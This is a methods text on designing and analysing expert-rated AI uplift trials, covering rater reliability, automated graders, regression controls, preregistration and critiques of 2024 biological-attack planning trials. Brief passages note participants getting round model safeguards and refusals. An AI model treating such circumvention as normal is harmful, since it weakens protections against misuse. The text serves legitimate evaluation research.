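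The grading-scale experiment by Li and colleagues shows that two panels can each agree internally while disagreeing with each other. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored answers to 25 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students' average had a reliability of 0.88 and the models' average 0.82. If both panels had measured the same quality in the same way, the agreement between their averages should have been about √(0.88 × 0.82), or 0.85, but it was 0.57. At least one panel was therefore consistently measuring something else, which could not be detected from either panel's reliability alone.

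High reliability doesn't guarantee that a panel's raters are all judging the same quality. Ellis imagines a test in which half the questions measure one trait and half measure an unrelated one. A standard estimate of its reliability rises from 0.35 with four questions to 0.80 with twenty, although the questions are no more consistent with one another. Something similar would happen if half the petunia specialists scored scientific accuracy and the other half scored how easy the instructions were to follow.

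### Averaging, discussion and a third rater

When raters disagree, researchers can average their scores, ask them to discuss the item, or bring in someone else. Each method affects the independence of the ratings, which the Spearman–Brown formula depends on.

Averaging raters' scores does not remove an error they all share. Averaging works well when raters differ because they are slightly harsh, lenient or careless, but badly when one of them has noticed something important. If one specialist scores a set of instructions 2 because an essential step is missing, and another overlooks this and scores it 8, the average of 5 indicates a mediocre plan when the plan is useless.

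Discussion can fix this, since the specialist who saw the missing step can point it out. But the group may follow its most senior or most confident member. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts exchange reasons without the social pressure. Experts answer alone and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own answers over one or more further rounds. Only the first-round answers are independent. Experts may move towards the middle of the group's answers just because they have seen the summary, so close agreement in the last round is weak evidence that they are right. Reliability should always be calculated from the scores that raters gave before any discussion.

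Calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree takes fewer ratings than always using three. For yes/no questions it gives the same result, provided the third rater doesn't see the earlier answers, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Suppose each rater independently gets 30% of items wrong. The first two are both wrong on 9% of items and disagree on 42%, and the third rater gets 30% of those disagreements wrong. The final error rate is 9% + 12.6%, or 21.6%, the same as for a majority of three, with an average of 2.42 ratings per item. On a graded scale the two methods can differ, because a third score changes the average even when the first two are close. The method also can't catch errors that the first two raters share, because those items don't get a third rating.

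In an uplift trial, it is sensible to collect independent scores, save them, and use their average in the main analysis. Raters can then discuss only the large gaps that come from a factual disagreement, such as whether a step is missing. They should stay blinded throughout, and the threshold for a large gap should be the same for both groups. Researchers can report the results before and after discussion to show whether the uplift depends on it.

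### Automated graders as extra raters

A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of items, several times each, for very little money. Pencharz and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each set of petunia instructions and used the median score. This reduces random variation, but ten runs of one grader aren't equivalent to a panel of ten raters, because the grader can be lenient about generic wording in every run.

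In the human check, experts regraded only answers that the grader had passed, so they could find scores that were too high but not scores that were too low. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader marks down a valid method if the rubric doesn't mention it.

Studies at RAND have been more favourable. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, report that their automated grader matched experts in preliminary tests but say a more rigorous study is needed. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five methods with five language models on four sets of material that experts had already graded. They measured the average gap between a grader's score and the experts' as a percentage of the scale's range, so an average error of half a point on a scale from 1 to 6 is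 10%.

The simplest method, giving the model the rubric in a single prompt, usually did best. Asking a model to improve the rubric first could make the results much worse. On a set of responses to harmful requests, it raised GPT-4.1's error from about 10% to 44%.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with three research assistants who had little training in biology. The assistants graded 48 biology answers with an average error of 18.7%, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1. Each assistant's run cost $240 and took about four hours, while the model's cost 16 cents and took 16 seconds.

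It is less clear how much better the model was. In a simple regression, its error on the biology answers was 5.3 percentage points lower than the assistants'. When Dev and colleagues added a separate effect for each grader, the gap fell to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. They call this their most conservative result, but it is hard to interpret. Every grader is either a person or a machine, so a full set of individual effects already accounts for any difference between people and machines. What remains is probably a comparison of one assistant with one run of the model. The regression's intercept supports this reading, because Dev and colleagues report it as the non-experts' mean error, at about 14%, but the non-experts' actual mean was 18.7%. The same objection applies to the result for a set of school essays, where the model's advantage was 3 points and statistically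 significant.

With only three people for each set, the study can't show much about non-experts in general, and Dev and colleagues describe it as a small pilot. A single language model wrote all the biology answers, so the results also can't show whether the grader would treat work done with and without a model equally, which matters for uplift trials.

Automated graders are less suited to interpretive tasks. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. It gave 59 of 60 interpretations the top score for coherence, so that scale was useless for telling them apart. It also marked some interpretations down for going beyond the speaker's literal words, though people had praised them for doing so. Han and colleagues recommend using automated scores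 to screen out weak models rather than to replace human judgement.

### Fitting a grader to human ratings

If an automated grader differs from people in a regular way, researchers can estimate the difference and correct for it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, do this with a framework called Bridge. It represents the machine's score for an answer as

machine score = β × human score + γ × features of the answer

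Both scores lie on an underlying continuous scale that the framework estimates from the ratings. Each feature, such as length, tone or formatting, has its own γ, which is positive if the feature counts for more in the machine's scores than in people's and negative if it counts for less. Researchers estimate β and γ from answers that both people and the machine have rated, then work backwards from new machine scores to predict how people would have rated those answers.

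Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six automated graders. Even without any features, the correction brought the machine scores closer to human ratings, with only 20 to 320 rated examples. With features included, γ for length was negative for all six, so they rewarded long answers less than people did. This was surprising because earlier work had found that language models favour long answers. Both findings can be true if graders score long answers higher but people do so to a greater degree.

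Correcting a machine score towards human ratings therefore means accepting whatever biases those ratings contain. On one benchmark, γ for length was −0.39 for GPT-4.1. If β is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than average but otherwise ordinary, a machine score of 2.0 becomes a predicted human score of 2.39. The correction is an improvement if longer answers are more useful, but if people are just impressed by length, it adds their bias to a grader that had less of it. The data can't be used to tell which is true, because the calculation treats the human score as the standard. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge this, describing Bridge as reducing inconsistencies with whatever reference researchers choose.

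The same is true of any grader that researchers train, prompt or select to match people. A grader that perfectly copied Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers would also miss errors in answers that sound authoritative, and its agreement with them would look like proof of quality. Close agreement between automated and human scores, as in FVH-Bench, therefore does not by itself show that the scores are accurate.

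An automated grader can still supplement a human panel by scoring every item. Researchers can then ask for another human rating wherever the grader's score differs sharply from the panel's, using the same rule for both groups. To find out whether the grader or the panel is more accurate, researchers have to test both on harmless items with known outcomes.

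## Fitting a regression with control variables

Once the ratings are reliable enough to use, the simplest way to compare the groups is to subtract one group's average score from the other's. This is enough if access to the model was assigned at random and every rater judged equal numbers of items from both groups, as in the assignment plan for the petunia trial. But a specialist may fall ill and be replaced by a harsher one, or one group may happen to contain more biologists. A regression can adjust for differences like these, but the wrong control variables can introduce new errors.

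### Building the equation

A regression for a rater study splits each rating into parts:

score = intercept + model access + participant background + task + rater + error

In symbols, this is

y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂X + τ + s + ε

The example values below fit the petunia trial described earlier, in which the model group averaged 5.8 with two biology courses each and the comparison group averaged 4.6 with one.

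| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| y | The rating that one rater gives one set of instructions | 6 |
| β₀ | Intercept: the expected score when every other term is zero | 4.1 |
| A | Access: 1 if the participant had the model, 0 if not | 1 |
| β₁ | Access coefficient: the gap in points between otherwise similar people with and without the model | 0.7 |
| X | Background: the number of biology courses taken | 2 |
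| β₂ | Points associated with each course | 0.5 |
| τ | How much higher or lower scores on this task tend to be than on the standard task | 0 |
| s | Severity: how far this rater scores above or below the average rater | −1 |
| ε | Error: whatever the other terms leave unexplained | 1.2 |

The equation predicts 4.1 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 4.8 for this rating. The rater gave a 6, so the error is 1.2. Ordinary regression uses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

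The intercept describes the group that researchers code as zero. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts rated ideas from people, ideas from an AI, and AI ideas that a person had re-ranked. The intercept is the average score for human ideas, and each kind of AI idea has its own coefficient, similar to an access coefficient. A study without a human group has to choose another baseline. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared ratings of four chatbots' answers and used one chatbot as the baseline, so its coefficients rank the chatbots but can't show uplift over a search engine. It also included a term for each question so that a chatbot would not look worse just because its questions were harder.

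### What the access coefficient means

If researchers assigned access at random, β₁ estimates the average effect of access even without control variables, because random assignment balances the groups on average, including on characteristics nobody measured (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018, *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*).

A randomized comparison measures the effect of being offered a model, which may differ from the effect of using one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work on laboratory tasks for eight weeks with or without AI models. Some people in the model group hardly used the models, while others exchanged more than a million tokens (fragments of words) with them. The comparison between the groups averages over all of them. That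 average is often the right quantity for setting policy on releasing a model, because real users also differ in how much they use it.

Interpreting the coefficient also requires assuming that everyone in the model group had roughly the same access and that no one else had any. The specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said both assumptions can easily fail in AI studies, since developers update models during a study and help leaks between groups. Both happened on a small scale in the laboratory trial. Two new models came out while it was running, and 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to using AI occasionally. Leakage usually makes uplift look smaller than it is, but Hong and colleagues found that excluding these four people changed none of the conclusions.

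If participants chose for themselves whether to use a model, β₁ is only the gap between users and non-users with the same values of the control variables. It equals the effect of using the model if those variables capture everything that influences both the choice and the score. Two people who each took two biology courses may still differ in many ways if one enjoys new software and the other avoids it.

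### Strict raters can hide uplift

A study with perfect random assignment of participants can still go wrong when researchers hand out the items for rating. Suppose that strict raters score every item 1 point low and lenient raters score every item 1 point high. The model really adds 0.8 points to plans that would otherwise deserve a 5. Strict raters happen to judge 70% of the model-assisted plans but only 30% of the others:

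| | With the model | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict raters | 4.8 (70% of plans) | 4.0 (30% of plans) | 0.8 |
| Lenient raters | 6.8 (30% of plans) | 6.0 (70% of plans) | 0.8 |
| All ratings | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |

Lenient and severe raters both score the model-assisted plans 0.8 points higher, but the two groups' overall averages are identical. The uneven assignment of raters lowers the model group's average by 0.4 points and raises the other group's by 0.4, which cancels the uplift. If the lenient raters had judged 70% of the model-assisted plans instead, the apparent uplift would have been 1.6 points.

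Adding a separate term for each rater solves the problem, because the regression then compares plans that the same rater judged, and β₁ returns to 0.8. This works only if some raters judged plans from both groups.

### Repeated ratings of the same plan

Ordinary regression treats every rating as a fresh piece of evidence. Suppose that four raters each score 100 plans, giving 400 ratings, and that two ratings of the same plan have a correlation of 0.5. The second rating of a plan partly repeats what the first one showed. With N ratings, m per plan and a correlation of r within a plan, the equivalent number of independent ratings is

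N / [1 + (m − 1)r] = 400 / [1 + 3 × 0.5] = 160

Statisticians call this problem clustering. If a regression ignores it and treats the 400 ratings as independent, the confidence interval will be too narrow by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. As with reliability, adding raters brings diminishing returns. Doubling the panel to eight raters per plan would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only to about 178, while doubling the number of plans would raise it to 320.

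The mistake is easy to make with large datasets. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 101,286 safety judgements, but these came from 252 raters and covered only 1,340 conversations. If two judgements of the same conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the dataset would be equivalent to about 12,000 independent judgements for comparing groups of conversations. Homan and colleagues add that judgements also cluster by rater, so each one belongs to two overlapping groups, which simpler methods such as ordinary regression can't represent.

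### The mixed-effects form

A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of clustering. For a study in which each participant writes one plan, it is

y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂X + τ + u + s + ε

The new term, u, is how much better or worse a plan is than the rest of the equation predicts, and every rating of that plan shares it. The regression treats the values of u as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width, rather than estimating a separate coefficient for each plan. It can treat the severity terms, s, in the same way. Terms treated this way are called random effects, while ordinary coefficients such as β₁ are called fixed effects. If participants write several plans each, the equation needs one random effect for the participant and another for the plan.

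The regression has to treat plans as random effects here. Each plan was written either with the model or without it, so a full set of fixed plan terms would account for any difference between the groups, and β₁ could not be estimated. The same problem affected Dev and colleagues' comparison of human and automated graders.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, write out their regression in full. They used it to compare features of participants' written responses, such as length, with and without AI models:

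y = μ + u + sA + v + ε

Here μ is the average for one set of questions in one group, u is the participant, v is the question, and s (not severity here) is how far a participant's change with access differs from the average change. The s term matters because ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having the models and working without them. Hundreds of answers can give a precise estimate of how much the models helped those ten people, but a much less precise estimate of how much the models would help people in general.

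Mixed-effects regressions sometimes fail to reach a stable answer. When this happened, Zhang and colleagues first removed the s term, then fell back on ordinary regression with fixed question terms and clustered standard errors. Clustered standard errors don't change the coefficients, but they widen the intervals to account for repeated observations. They work well with many clusters but tend to be too small with only ten or so.

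Random effects are better at measuring uncertainty than at removing bias. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* fits a regression with random effects for reviewers and ideas, and goes too far in describing these as accounting for "all the possible confounders". A random effect for an idea allows for some ideas being better than others, but it can't show whether the people who wrote the human ideas were unusually tired or talented.

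Even for rater severity, random effects remove only part of the bias when strict raters judge more of one group's items. A regression with random effects assumes that severity is unrelated to access and pulls each rater's estimated severity towards zero, especially if the rater has judged few items. In the example with strict and lenient raters, suppose that scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 2 points. Random effects would then recover about 0.7 of the 0.8 points with 30 ratings per rater, but only about 0.5 with 10. Fixed rater terms recover 0.8 on average in both cases, so they are the better choice when the assignment is lopsided, though the choice hardly matters when it is balanced.

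### The ordinal form

The equations so far treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomised experiment at a machine learning conference, openly makes this approximation for reviewers' scores from 1 to 6. Ordinal regression avoids it. It assumes that each item has an underlying quality Z on a continuous scale, and that raters move up a point whenever Z, plus some random variation, passes a cut-off:

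P(rating above k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Z − cₖ)), where Z = β₁A + β₂X + τ + u + s

P is a probability, e is about 2.718, and cₖ is the cut-off between rating k and the next one up. The regression estimates the cut-offs from the data, so they needn't be evenly spaced. They take the place of the intercept. Maia Polo and colleagues use this kind of equation for the human ratings in Bridge.

Suppose that raters sort plans into "would fail", "might work" and "would work", that the cut-offs are −1 and 1, and that β₁ is 1. For an otherwise average plan the probabilities are:

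| | Would fail | Might work | Would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model (Z = 0) | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| With the model (Z = 1) | 12% | 38% | 50% |

The coefficient β₁ now means that the odds of a rating above any given cut-off are multiplied by e^β₁, here about 2.7, rather than that the rating changes by β₁ points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 27% chance means odds of about 0.37.

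Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that participants with AI models were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Participants' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The gap between the two ratios is larger when success is common. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 50% success rate to only 81%, about 1.6 times as high. Reporting the predicted percentages alongside the odds ratio prevents the confusion.

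This form of ordinal regression also assumes that access multiplies the odds by the same amount at every cut-off. In the earlier example of student cards rated from 1 to 5, the generator multiplied the odds of a 2 or more by 2.25 and of a 3 or more by 4, left the odds of a 4 or more unchanged, and multiplied the odds of a 5 by 0.63. A single coefficient would average these into a moderate improvement and hide the drop in excellent cards. Researchers should check the effect at each cut-off before relying on one coefficient.

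The answers also need a natural order. Homan and colleagues code "safe" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2, which treats "unsure" as a moderate degree of danger. But a rater might have been unsure because the conversation made no sense. The order is clearer in the laboratory trial, where Hong and colleagues recorded the last step each person reached in a procedure. Few people finished everything, so a count of successes contained little information. The ordinal analysis also used partial progress, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that access helped, depending on the task.

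### Length and the effect that runs through it

Raters may reward length for its own sake, which is a reason to control for it. But length is a post-treatment variable, meaning that access can change it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access added about 38 words to a response.

Suppose that access raises plans' scores by 0.9 points in total. It adds 200 words of detail, each 100 words are worth 0.3 points, and the remaining 0.3 points come from better ideas:

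0.9 = 2 × 0.3 + 0.3

The coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the regression includes length. The regression then compares plans of equal length, so the coefficient no longer includes added detail as part of the model's effect.

The 0.9 measures how much better people's plans are when they have the model, which is what most uplift trials are designed to find out. Useful detail is part of the help, so subtracting its value could make a useful model look almost useless. The 0.3 is relevant to a narrower question, such as whether the model improves the ideas in a plan as well as adding detail. It might interest a developer who is considering a limit on the length of answers.

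Neither number is right if raters are simply impressed by long documents. The 0.9 then includes their bias, and the 0.3 excludes both the bias and any useful detail that added length. Regression can't separate bias from useful detail, because both appear in the data as longer plans with higher scores. Setting page limits and specific questions before scoring is a better remedy. Researchers can also report length as a separate result, as *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* does with the length of reviews.

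Even the 0.3 is hard to estimate. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024) point out that something unmeasured may affect both the variable in the middle (here length) and the outcome. Suppose that participants who are one standard deviation more skilled write 100 more words and also score 0.5 points higher for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose too that differences in style cause as much variation in length as skill does. If nobody measured skill, a regression that controls for length would estimate the remaining effect of access as −0.2 on average, as if the model made people's ideas worse.

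This happens because the regression compares participants whose plans are equally long. Someone who had the model and still wrote a plan no longer than the typical unaided one is probably less skilled than the unaided participant they are compared with. Controlling for length therefore undoes the balance in skill that random assignment created. The total effect of 0.9 is unaffected as long as the regression leaves out length.

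Cinelli and colleagues describe a real case from medicine in which babies of smokers are more likely to die than other babies, but the pattern reverses among babies with a low birth weight. Smoking does not protect small babies. A plausible explanation is that smoking lowers birth weight, so small babies of non-smokers must be small for some other reason, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

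Researchers often make this kind of mistake, even in experiments. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. They found that 35 controlled for a variable that the treatment could have affected, or dropped participants based on such a variable. Nine did so even though the same article had shown that the treatment affected the variable. The resulting bias can be any size and in either direction.

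### Plans that nobody submitted

Leaving items out of an analysis can cause the same bias as adding a bad control variable. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails from people with either Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, but this was no longer a fair experiment, because the name affected who replied and the two sets of replies therefore came from different kinds of officials.

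Rating only the plans that participants submit creates the same problem. Suppose each group has 20 able participants and 10 who struggle. Without the model, the able participants score 6 out of 10 and the others submit nothing. With it, the able participants score 6.5 and the others score 4. The model helped everyone, yet the submitted plans average 6.0 without it and about 5.7 with it. If researchers instead score a missing plan as 0, the averages are 4.0 and about 5.7. A zero is reasonable if having no plan is as bad as having a useless one, but researchers should choose the rule before they know how many plans are missing.

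In the laboratory trial, the choice affected whether the difference on one task was statistically significant. Among everyone assigned, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the comparison group succeeded, and the difference was not significant. Among the 128 people with near-complete attendance, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Access to the model could have influenced who kept coming, so the 64 people who stayed in each group may not have been equally able. Hong and colleagues sensibly report both results and treat the one that includes everyone as the main analysis.

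### Which control variables to use

For a randomised uplift trial, the usual candidates fall into place fairly easily:

| Control variable | Use it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes | Removes differences in difficulty |
| Rater | Yes | Removes differences in severity |
| Skill, measured beforehand | Yes | Explains variation in scores and corrects chance imbalances |
| Experience with AI, measured beforehand | Yes | The same, and shows who benefits most |
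| Time spent on the task | No | Access can shorten or lengthen it |
| Amount of model use | No | Exists only because of access |
| Participant's confidence afterwards | No | Access can raise it |
| Rater's guess about who had the model | No | Depends partly on how good the plan is |
| Length or amount of detail | Depends on the question | Part of the total effect, but not of the effect at equal length |
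| Number of sources cited | Depends on the question | The same as length |

Control variables measured before random assignment can make an estimate more precise, though it is valid without them. In the petunia trial, the standard deviation within groups was 2 points, and the confidence interval extended about 1 point on each side of the estimate. If a biology test taken beforehand has a correlation of 0.6 with the scores, it explains 36% of their variation. Controlling for it narrows the interval to about 0.8 points on each side, as if the trial had 94 participants instead of 60. A short test costs much less than 34 more participants. The gain is smaller if the test predicts scores poorly, and many weak control variables can make a small trial less precise.

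Controlling for time spent is misleading for the same reason that controlling for length is. If a model lets people finish in one hour instead of three, the few people in the comparison group who also finish in an hour have probably given up early. Controlling for amount of use is worse, because everyone in the comparison group has a value of zero. If amount of use enters the regression alongside access, the access coefficient describes people who had the model but never used it.

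Comparing heavy and light users within the model group doesn't show the effect of use either. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of use and success on one task, and concluded that this counts against a simple relationship between more use and better results. The evidence for this is thin, because the odds ratio was 1.39 with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with anything from some harm to a large benefit. People who are struggling may also ask a model more questions, which would hide a benefit from using it.

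Prior experience with AI can be included as an ordinary control variable, which explains some of the variation in scores. Multiplying it by access gives an interaction term, whose coefficient measures whether access helps experienced users more than beginners. In the laboratory trial, this interaction was not significant for the one task that Hong and colleagues examined, but tests of interactions need far more participants than tests of an average effect.

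Researchers have to choose carefully when to ask participants about their experience. The laboratory trial collected its baseline surveys at the fifth session, after people had started work with or without the models. A few days with a model probably can't change how many biology courses someone remembers taking, but it could change how experienced with AI they feel. Asking just before the task is also risky. Blackwell and colleagues warn that questions asked before a treatment can change how people respond to it, and that some of these priming effects last for weeks. For example, participants who have just described their skill with chatbots may feel handicapped when they learn that they can't use one. Asking at recruitment, among many other questions, seems the best compromise.

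If participants choose whether to use a model, controlling for a variable can bias the comparison even if it was measured beforehand. Suppose people take an optional course in computational botany because they like either computers or plants. Those who like computers are more likely to choose the model, and those who like plants write better instructions. Among people who took the course, those with little interest in computers mostly took it because they like plants. Controlling for the course therefore makes non-users look better than they otherwise would, even though the course affects neither model use nor the quality of the instructions. Cinelli and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what before choosing control variables, instead of adding every available variable.

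### Confounders that nobody measured

A regression can't adjust for a variable that isn't in the data, but researchers can calculate how strong such a variable would have to be to change their conclusion. This calculation is called a sensitivity analysis.

Suppose that participants in the petunia trial had chosen their own tools, and that the gap is 0.7 points after adjusting for biology courses. Critics suspect that keen gardeners were more likely to choose the model. The bias from leaving out keenness is the number of points that keenness adds to a score, multiplied by the difference between the groups in the share of keen gardeners (among people with equal numbers of courses). Subtracting it from 0.7 gives the corrected effect:

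| Difference in share of keen gardeners | Keenness adds 0.5 points | Adds 1 point | Adds 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 40 percentage points | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 60 percentage points | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Only the most extreme combination reverses the result, but several others nearly eliminate it. Researchers can judge which cells are realistic by comparing them with the effect of a variable they measured. Adjusting for biology courses reduced the gap by 0.5 points, from 1.2 to 0.7. Another confounder of the same strength would reduce it to 0.2. A careful reader would then treat the 0.7 as weak evidence, even if its confidence interval is narrow, because the interval accounts for chance but not confounding.

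Researchers who randomly assign access do not need to control for other variables to estimate the effect of access. They still need to do so for claims about anything they did not randomise, such as the amount of use or the participant's experience.

### Choosing the equation before seeing the results

A study with six optional control variables has 64 possible regressions, since each variable can be included or left out. If researchers can also treat the scale as numerical or ordinal, and have three defensible rules for excluding items, there are 384. Some of these will show more uplift than others by luck alone. Someone who tries a dozen and reports the most striking one will tend to exaggerate the effect, and the published confidence interval won't account for the search. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who expects uplift may keep looking for mistakes after a disappointing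 result and stop after a pleasing one.

The main safeguard is preregistration, which means lodging a dated plan of the analysis with a public registry. For a rater study the plan should contain the equation itself, including:

- the rule for combining scores
- the control variables and when they will be measured
- whether raters are fixed or random effects
- how to score missing plans and refusals
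- what to do if the regression fails to reach an answer

The sequence of fallbacks that Zhang and colleagues describe belongs in such a plan, because it would otherwise give researchers several chances to choose.

Researchers can preregister a study and still make sensible changes. Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial before it began and planned a standard test for comparing two percentages. Only nine people completed the main sequence of tasks, too few for that test to be accurate, so the team switched to an exact test. They registered the detailed plan before they knew who was in which group, and at that stage they also lowered the threshold for success on one task. The paper discloses both changes. Since the team couldn't see which group a change would favour, readers have little reason to suspect that they chose it for its effect on the result.

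The same trial shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. In the registered analysis, 4 of 77 people with the models completed the main sequence, compared with 5 of 76 without them, so the model group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's. After seeing the results, the team fitted mixed-effects regressions that combined all five tasks. The regression they selected gave a ratio of 1.32 for the same sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate rose above 1 because the regression also used data from the other tasks, where the model group mostly did better.

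Both analyses are defensible. The registered one makes fewer assumptions but rests on nine successes. The later one uses much more of the data but assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on others. Hong and colleagues label it post hoc. They chose among four candidate regressions by cross-validation, which tests how well each one predicts results left out when fitting it. This is much better than choosing the regression by the size of the effect it finds. They report that all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though the results for individual tasks differed. It is reasonable to treat the later estimate as a prediction for the next trial to test.

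## Deciding whether a rated difference counts as uplift

Researchers need a rule for deciding whether an estimated difference and its confidence interval show uplift. Some report uplift whenever the gain is statistically significant. Others also require the gain to reach a minimum size. A more cautious rule treats a model as giving uplift unless the trial rules out a gain of that minimum size.

Suppose that four versions of the petunia trial, scored from 0 to 10, give the results below, and that the researchers care about gains of 1 point or more:

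| Gain and 95% interval | Significant? | Significant and at least 1 point? | Gain of 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | No | No | Yes |
| 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.9 (−0.2 to 2.0) | No | No | No |
| 1.5 (0.4 to 2.6) | Yes | Yes | No |

For the gain of 0.9, researchers who look for significance would report that they found no uplift, while those who follow the cautious rule would say they could not exclude it. Much of the argument over expert-scored planning trials is about results like this one.

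### The trials of 2024

Three organisations published such trials in 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, so the trials matter now mainly for their methods.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes a RAND trial in which twelve teams of three researchers each wrote an attack plan for one of four scenarios. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, a different one for each team. Eight adjudicators, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9, met for two days to discuss them, and then gave final scores. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score in the "satisfactory"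 part of the scale.

Three extra teams, all with a model, brought the total to 15. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The other was skilled at getting round models' safeguards, and its plan got the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues conclude that scores varied more with who was on a team than with whether it had a model. This is plausible, but only four experts scored the top plan, and they did so without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

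OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, all working alone. A random half of each cohort could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five research tasks, and graders who did not know which group each person was in scored the answers from 1 to 10. Access to the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no correction.

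The experts' larger gain doesn't show that GPT-4 helps experts more, because they had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. One specialist scored the answers, a second confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. Confirming a score means seeing it first, so the agreement between the two specialists is weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

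OpenAI also noticed that people with the model wrote longer answers containing more relevant details. Their completeness scores were higher by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. But people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find, so part of the difference may reflect what participants recorded rather than what they learned. Length is a post-treatment variable, so controlling for it in a regression would not have separated these two explanations.

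*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Experts scored four stages of each plan for qualities such as accuracy and detail, revised their scores through a Delphi process, and combined them into one score. Meta found "no significant uplift" and judged the risk from releasing the models to be low. The paper mentions a power analysis showing that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't give the number of teams or the size of the difference, so readers can't tell whether the trial came close to ruling out uplift or was too small to find it.

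Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that the verdicts from RAND and OpenAI depended heavily on sample size, since the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's trial. In RAND's trial, however, the teams without a model did better, so the same difference across enough teams would have shown that the models made plans worse.

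Walsh also argued that a score doesn't show why a plan fails. OpenAI's graders gave no credit for advanced steps if a preliminary one was missing, so someone who made a single early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This makes sense if the missing step would stop the whole attempt. But it also means that a model's help with an early step might raise a score by several points, while equally good help with a later step might not raise it at all.

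### One-sided tests and multiple comparisons

RAND used a two-sided test, which treats a large gap in either direction as evidence of an effect. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for a gain. If the measured gap is in the expected direction, a one-sided test halves the p-value. In the version of the petunia trial with 10 people per group, for example, the p-value would fall from nearly 0.2 to nearly 0.1. RAND's p-value would rise from 0.64 to 0.68 under a one-sided test, because the gap went the other way.

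One-sided tests suit a safety question because worse attack plans would not be a reason to restrict a model. They also need fewer participants than two-sided tests to detect a real gain. But researchers have to choose the test before seeing the results, because switching from a two-sided test afterwards would halve the p-value of any gain.

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If a model has no effect, 20 independent tests with a cut-off of 0.05 have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. OpenAI's trial had five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, so correcting for all 50 comparisons would lower the cut-off to 0.001.

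Walsh reports that critics of OpenAI objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction. Without any correction, 50 tests would probably have produced at least one false positive. But the test results were correlated, because someone who gives an accurate answer is also likely to give a complete one. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for correlated results, so it is more likely to miss real effects.

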